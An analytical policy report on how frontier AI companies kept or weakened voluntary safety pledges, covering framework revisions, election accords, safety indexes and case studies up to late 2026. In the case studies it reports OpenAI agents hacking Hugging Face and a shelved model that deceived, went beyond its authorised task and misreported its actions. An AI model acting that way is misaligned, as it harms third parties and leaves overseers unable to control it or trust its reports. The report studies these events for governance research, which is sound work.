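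*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology (ITU), cites a tracker run by campaigners. According to the tracker, six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short.

By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June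 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and helps companies write them. It has an interest in their spread, but anyone can check its count. METR found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development of a model. Several companies therefore left out the parts that could have kept them from releasing a product.

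In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. The Seoul pledge set a clear test for whether a framework existed, but let each company decide how precise its thresholds would be.

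### The 2024 election accord

Technology companies made another set of promises in February 2024, before elections in many countries. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They pledged to detect and respond to AI-generated content meant to deceive voters, and to be open with the public about their efforts. Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had seen too little action. After the accord expired, Just Security noted that it had set few concrete benchmarks.

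A year after the signing, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which compared what the companies had reported on three occasions. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the companies what they were doing to keep their pledges, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent the accord's website a progress report covering the period up to September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information, and 12 replied.

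Companies evidently found a senator harder to ignore than a campaign group, which fits the idea that they respond to people who can make laws. So few may have answered the Brennan Center because the American election was over by December, but that doesn't explain the poor response to the accord's own website before the election. Writing to a senator takes a company little effort, so the difference is better evidence of who can make companies report than of who can make them act.

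Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted whatever the companies said as true. According to its appendix, about two thirds of its "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports did not address the commitment.

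Google's ratings show how much a rating depended on what the company wrote. In its update for the accord's website, Google said generally that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated its commitment to educating the public as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy, and the same commitment counted as met. The higher rating did not necessarily mean that Google had done more for voters.

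Failing to report still matters because transparency was one of the accord's eight commitments. Its effect on elections is unknown. The Brennan Center says there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't show the accord worked.

### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of safety frameworks from the 12 companies that had published one, along with each company's statements about its revisions. The study tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions, matching each old commitment to its counterpart in the new version and looking for commitments that had been added.

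Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what would trigger it, how binding it was or what would follow. Zhu then read the company's changelog or announcement and asked whether a reader who saw nothing else would know about the change. A change was classed as announced if that reader could identify it and its direction, partially announced if the company mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to it, and silent if the company didn't mention the change at all.

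The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account fails to identify. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, then

strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes to its framework between versions 3.0 and 3.1. It announced 14, partially announced 10 and left 3 unmentioned. The share of unannounced changes is 48% (13 of 27) if partially announced changes count as unannounced, and 11% (3 of 27) if they don't.

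| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
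| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, companies left 30% of changes unannounced by the lenient count. The strict count was 64% because it also included the third of changes that companies only partially announced, for instance by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which. The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of them.

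Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, just under half of all changes were weakenings or removals. Companies were adding commitments while loosening old ones, and Meta added far more than it loosened. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

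By the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of the changes that weakened their pledges, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. In one revision, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

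The difference appears in seven of the eight revisions, so it is unlikely to be one company's habit. But the result is less certain than the statistical test indicates, because there were only 54 strengthenings and the test assumes that every change is independent, although the same people made the changes in each revision at the same time.

Of the two explanations Zhu considers, Meyer and Rowan's account of policies adopted for display fits better, since a company that wants to look responsible would talk more about what it had added. This need not be deliberate, because the staff who write the changelog may be proudest of their new work. The other explanation is that they summarise a revision by theme and overlook the details, but then they should overlook improvements about as often as weakenings.

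Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, including the first pass and the reliability checks. Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, their results often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. Another coder would probably change the headline figures by a few points, but weakenings also outnumbered strengthenings in both models' coding. The models coded Anthropic's documents as well as its competitors'. Anthropic's results are close to the average, so there is no obvious favouritism, though human coders could check this with the data that Zhu has released.

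Companies already know an easy way to make revisions visible: publishing marked-up copies that show every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one of these in full and found five material changes, all of which appeared in the marked-up copy, while Anthropic's written summaries missed two. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was loosening promises that it would have had to keep alone, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent by the strict standard.

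A company can weaken a commitment without breaking it, and some of the old wording may have been worth removing. Unannounced changes are more of a practical problem for anyone who scores a company against its current framework, because unless someone compares the versions, each change lowers the standard without affecting the score.

### Responses to outside findings

The White House signatories had agreed to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses in their models. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues studied what companies did after receiving such reports. They collected 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and testing organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these evaluations, they classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable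 model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response for 154 of those (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

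That demanding test will miss some real improvements. A company might fix a flaw without mentioning the outsider who found it, perhaps because its staff already knew about the flaw or it didn't want to publicize the problem. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by repeating their tests on later versions of the models, which would at least show whether the flaws were gone.

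Governments added little pressure. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. King and Lenox thought Responsible Care needed penalties from informed outsiders. Frontier AI now has many informed outsiders, but they can rarely impose penalties or get anyone else to do so.

### The July 2026 safety index

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), carried by NPR Illinois in July 2026, reported that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The study was the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades drew on public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety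 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports which companies answered the survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | No |
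| xAI | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | No |

The four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest overall scores. Careless companies may be more secretive, or the experts may have marked companies down because they had less evidence about them. Ten of the 37 indicators also cover information sharing, so a company that publishes little loses marks there. Like Wang and colleagues' study, the ranking puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, but both studies give higher scores to companies that publish more, which makes the agreement weaker confirmation.

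The panel's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute says some of them now make such a pause depend on what competitors do, much as TikTok did with fact-checking. Zhu's more detailed comparison also found that the main revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened far more commitments than they strengthened. Meta weakened its promise to pause but added 57 commitments, and its overall grade rose from D to D+.

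The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the experts share its concerns. The index gives the average of the experts' grades but not the individual grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers choose which safety controls to add. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had no framework on METR's list.

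The Future of Life Institute says the index is meant to pressure companies through their reputations. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first but that more than half now answer it, which he took as a sign that they care. But answering a survey takes little effort. The institute had published three earlier editions since November 2024, and four of the highest-ranked companies still weakened a promise that could be very expensive to keep. They might have weakened it further without the publicity, but the grades can't show that.

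### From documents to conduct and cause

Documents can show what a company disclosed and how it worded its promises, but they are much weaker evidence of how it behaved. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The score and the report could both be accurate, because a company can test for every risk on the list and still leave too little time to act on the results. The scoring rules excluded press reports, so the Post's account could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

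Documents also seldom show what a company would have done without the pledge. The publication of frameworks after Seoul is a partial exception, because that pledge set a deadline. Anthropic had started using its framework in September 2023, so the Seoul pledge can't have prompted it. But the earliest xAI draft in Zhu's collection is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The deadline is the obvious explanation for that timing, and it probably hurried other companies too. The timing is much weaker evidence that xAI tested or released its models differently afterwards.

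Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing a pledge, companies report what they did for each commitment, so that outsiders can judge whether signing changed anything. Such a report would still be the company's own account, so dated internal records of managers' decisions would be more convincing.

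## Case records of AI pledges that became costly

AI companies seldom publish dated records of their managers' decisions, but evidence often emerges once a promise becomes hard to keep. A researcher resigns and says why, a safety report comes out weeks after the product, or a newspaper obtains company emails. This evidence sometimes shows who knew what and when, which rules out explanations that don't fit the order of events.

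One good case can show that a mechanism exists, or that it was too weak to work alone, but not how often it operates. Most of these cases became known because somebody complained or leaked information. Companies that quietly kept a promise despite the burden may have left no record, and those that secretly broke one had good reason to avoid leaving any. So even if most of the well-known promises failed, that wouldn't show that most promises fail.

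### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" and set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. The 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The announcement also gave no schedule, so the team could have received very little in the first year without a clear breach.

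OpenAI's products needed the same chips. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20%. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

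Only insiders could have noticed this breach, because nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips. The company lost senior researchers, and Leike joined its competitor Anthropic within weeks, but there is no sign that it lost customers. The case fits the prediction that companies neglect promises when outsiders can't see a breach, but it doesn't confirm that prediction. The chips were so valuable that OpenAI might have made the same choice even if outsiders could have seen it.

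### Google's late safety report

Google agreed in the 2023 White House pledges to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without such a report. Journalists noticed within days. Google published a short document on the model's safety on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

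Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so by Google's standard the report was early. Critics replied that the public had been using the model since March. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

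To keep the promise as its critics understood it, Google would have had to finish the report sooner or delay a launch in a fast-moving race. Publishing the report late brought some weeks of bad publicity. The publicity may have sped up the report, or Google may have planned to publish in April anyway. Visibility does less to protect a promise when the company can dispute what it promised, and Google could plausibly deny any breach because the pledges never said whether an experimental version counted as a release.

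### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had never publicly announced such a pause, so it seems to have withdrawn the commitment before it required one.

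Its reason, given in the new framework, was that if one developer paused while others kept training and releasing models without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". This argument is serious because a careful company that stops alone gives up its place at the frontier, and the public may gain nothing if a careless company reaches the same capabilities a few months later.

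Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that the change was understandable, but worried that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the argument was just as good in 2023. Anthropic had competitors then too, and a promise to stop alone matters only if others keep going. Anthropic could answer that in 2023 it still had reason to hope that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules.

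Anthropic's later conduct fits its stated reason fairly well. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop work on frontier AI. A company that would accept a pause only if its rivals paused too would say this, but so would one that wanted credit for supporting a pause without having to pause. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of company it is until someone offers a joint pause.

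Withdrawing the promise doesn't seem to have harmed Anthropic much. In July, the Future of Life Institute counted the change against the company but still graded it higher than any of its competitors. By late September, Anthropic had issued a prospectus for a public share offering.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem differently. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said that it would first do four things:

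1. rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, but there is a reasonable case for it. An unconditional promise fails, whatever its wording, once competition makes keeping it worse for the company than breaking it. A clause like OpenAI's lets a company promise only what it intends to do and requires it to tell the public when it does less. The clause might also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, since any advantage would disappear once OpenAI followed.

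The case against the clause is that it weakens the promise when the public most needs it. Suppose every careful company had such a clause and one careless company released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. The others could then reduce their safeguards to slightly above that level, and the least careful company would set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's third condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has increased. Each company could also tell itself that its own small adjustment made little difference.

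OpenAI's escape clause is still better than the condition TikTok attached to its fact-checking promises, which set no minimum and did not require TikTok to announce anything. But Anthropic's history gives little reason to think that an escape clause makes a promise last. From October 2024, Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the risk and pressed the American government to regulate, yet the company still dropped its promise to pause sixteen months later.

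The clause seems more likely to keep the document in place than to maintain the protection it promises. Its most useful part is the duty to announce an adjustment, because outsiders can check that. If several companies shared a standard, at least no single company would decide which safeguards count as "comparable". OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

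### OpenAI holds back Astra

By late July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, and said that none of the models it was about to release had taken part.

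In August 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to Astra, a model still in development. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

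Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the company's sacrifices. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored, and the security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company has some reason to exaggerate its sacrifices, but these claims are specific enough that a later leak could contradict them.

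Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting what it had done.

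### Rules, reputation or legal risk

Internal rules are a good explanation for what OpenAI did in August, because its actions matched them closely. It had written years earlier that Critical models were a special case, and since at least 2025 its *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards for them during development, before any release. But the rules did not require OpenAI to act as it did, because the framework lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. The rules also had not prevented the hack. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

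OpenAI's published rules explain the events of September less well. The 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, but not for deception. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore seems to have failed a standard that OpenAI had tightened only weeks before. Outsiders don't know exactly what that standard was, so they can't tell how strictly OpenAI applied it.

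Reputation probably mattered more after the hack. A second incident, with a model that the company's own tests had shown to be deceptive, would have been much harder to explain than the first. The day after the cancellation, Altman said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress and wanted to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Yet OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. If the company had shelved the model mainly to impress people, it would probably have announced the decision itself, though it may have been waiting for a better time.

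Legal and political risk rose over the same weeks. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. But Axios reports that OpenAI staff had already described the slowdown at a security conference in the first week of August, so the threat can't have started it. By the end of September, OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over the hack, which made another accident more expensive. The law now also requires some of OpenAI's safety practices, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

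OpenAI's decision in September has a simpler commercial explanation. Customers use these models to write code and carry out long tasks, and a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a worse product. OpenAI may have been protecting its customers as much as the public. The cost was also limited, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

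The most plausible account combines these. The hack raised what OpenAI stood to lose from another failure, and its framework gave managers a ready-made response in August. The September decision shows that a company will give up a launch when it has just had a public accident and its customers would also suffer from the defect. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that customers would love but that endangers other people. Many people were watching OpenAI in September 2026, so this case doesn't test the theoretical prediction that policies adopted for display fail when a company has to give up a launch and nobody outside is checking.

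### Staff as enforcers

Employees can enforce a promise because they see what outsiders can't and are hard to replace. In terms of the inequality, they raise both the chance that somebody notices a breach and the loss that follows. But their influence may not favour safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days they had prevailed over the board that was supposed to supervise him, and he was back. Many also had a financial stake, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company staying intact.

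Staff objections on safety grounds had mixed results. Leike's resignation embarrassed OpenAI but did not get his team its computing power. That same month, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares in the company unless they promised not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week and released former staff from them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to allow criticism and set up anonymous channels for raising concerns.

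The two episodes differed in expense. OpenAI could waive a contract term at little expense, but committing a fifth of its chips would have been very expensive. Responsible Care seems to have followed the same pattern, since peer pressure may have reduced accidents but not pollution that was expensive to cut. Two episodes at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but they give no reason to expect resignations alone to make a company keep an expensive promise.

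Warnings that stay inside the company may achieve even less. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report based on OpenAI's emails. According to the report, the company ignored concerns that staff raised about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Like INPO's inspectors at Peach Bottom, these employees identified a problem early but couldn't make anyone fix it, and the public learned about it only after the damage.

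On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

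The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was evaluating its models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't say whether the three went beyond what their work required or whether OpenAI would have treated an employee who had criticized it less the same way. Colleagues who believe that an ordinary conversation with an evaluator could end their careers will still have fewer such conversations,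 even if the company never intended that.

Staff are an unreliable substitute for outside monitoring. They know the most, but the company controls their jobs, shares and access to information. When they resign in protest, the company loses the people most likely to object next time.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, six companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities carries the signatures of leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, along with that of President Trump. It has four points, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe:

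1. Each company will have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work as intended.
3. An independent external auditor will assess the controls.
4. A committee of the company's board will evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

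Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, although he said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise. Duball notes that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' deceptive claims to consumers.

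The accord is more definite about auditing than the 2023 pledges. O'Brien and Miller observed in 2023 that some of those pledges called for outside oversight without saying who would do it or hold the companies accountable. The law firm Slaughter and May added that the companies already tested their models and that the pledge didn't explain what the testing would involve. The new accord doesn't name an auditor either, but whether a company has an auditor or a board committee is a yes-or-no question. The hacking clause is also a direct response to the events of that summer.

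The Joint Commitment has weaker publication requirements than the 2023 pledges. Those pledges required public reports on significant new models, which is how journalists caught Google. The Joint Commitment sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board and does not require the company to publish them. Responsible Care also added independent auditors, with no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. The Joint Commitment's auditors could do better if they test whether the controls stop a model from misbehaving, rather than whether the company has a procedure for it.

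Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking several of the steps or had previously promised to. Signatories may therefore score well on the accord without changing anything. The threat of legislation behind it is also weak. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. But earlier the same day Trump had promised not to limit AI development or support "guardrails". In 2023, by contrast, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Lyon's observation that governments tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when regulation is unlikely fits the 2026 accord much better than the 2023 commitments.

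### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine companies and a group of heads of state and government signed another text in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch copy lists nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the Joint Commitment. Hugging Face, the company hacked that summer, signed the declaration.

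The verbs vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from openly released models, and "recognize" the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. OpenAI signed the provision on reporting lines a month after dismissing three of its researchers.

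The signatories make a firm promise about outside evaluation in one paragraph and a weaker one in another. All of them commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. That would amount to co-regulation if the authorities had such standards, but the promise has no content until they do. In the paragraph about developers, the signatories support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing arrangements. A company that allows very little outside testing could say that it is keeping this weaker promise.

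| | White House pledges, 2023 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Easiest promise to check | A public report on each significant new model | An external auditor and a board committee | Evaluation findings in a standard public format |
| Outside checking | Testing by outsiders, none of them named | An independent auditor of the company's controls | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
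| Who sees the results | The public | The company's board | The public, except for sensitive findings |
| Deadline | None for most promises | None reported | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None, though governments say the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage |

The Paris text improves on the Joint Commitment mainly through its promise to publish evaluations in a common format in a shared public repository. Comparable results would let customers, journalists and officials tell careful companies from careless ones, which Lenox thought necessary to give each company its own reason to take care. Governments also commit to offer secure channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation. These could make staff more effective monitors, because they would no longer have to choose between telling their manager and telling a newspaper.

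Signing required little, though, even of companies that had not yet kept earlier promises. Mistral has no safety framework on METR's list despite its Seoul promise, yet in Paris it signed up to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. The signatories have not yet written that framework or set a date for finishing it.

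## Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are few in number, as nuclear operators were, and an accident at one company can damage them all. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and outsiders see less of what they do. The table compares them with the earlier cases. The conditions present when companies kept a promise were not necessarily the reasons they kept it.

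| Condition | Where it helped earlier | Where its absence hurt | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 26 nuclear operators, all in one body | Most chemical makers stayed outside Responsible Care | Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, and other capable developers did not |
| Visible breaches | Platforms reviewed hate speech notices faster after the Commission published each company's results | Chemical makers could not see how well fellow members followed the codes | Frameworks are public, but training, security and internal use are mostly hidden |
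| Shared reputation | Nuclear operators feared that one accident could turn the public against every plant | No clear case: chemical makers shared a reputation, and members still cut pollution no faster than outsiders | Strong since the Hugging Face hack |
| Low cost of compliance | Platforms shared hashes of terrorist material | Platforms dropped many of their promises on fact-checking | Publishing a document is cheap, but delaying a model is expensive |
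| Agreement on the harm | Images of child abuse | Disinformation | Wider for hacking and biological weapons than for loss of control |
| Leverage of customers and insurers | AstraZeneca required its DNA suppliers to screen orders | Private DNA buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen | Customers dislike unreliable models, but other people could suffer most of the harm |
| No rivals outside the scheme | Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators | DNA suppliers that skip screening can win orders from those that don't | Chinese developers are months behind |
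| Law behind the promise | NIH could withhold grants, and the NRC could close plants | Chemical makers could neglect pollution that the law did not regulate | Three state laws and an EU code, but no comparable federal law |

### Companies, customers and rivals

In the earlier worked example, a group of four companies kept its promises and a group of ten did not, because each breach does more to bring on regulation when there are fewer companies. The number of frontier developers in the United States is closer to four than to ten. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But small numbers have not led to agreement. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a White House official complained in September that the top companies "haven't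 agreed on anything".

Shared reputation seems to have mattered after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but Anthropic was the first to promise that outside evaluators could work inside the company. Anthropic may have feared that the public would blame the whole industry. It may also have seen a chance to improve its own reputation by looking more careful than OpenAI. Either motive could lead a company to make a promise quickly, but a company with the second motive has less reason to help its rivals become safer.

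Some promises cost much more to keep than others. A safety framework takes a few people some months to write, whereas slowing a training run ties up some of the most expensive equipment in the world. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after that year's incidents. Those slowdowns came during public alarm, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do without it.

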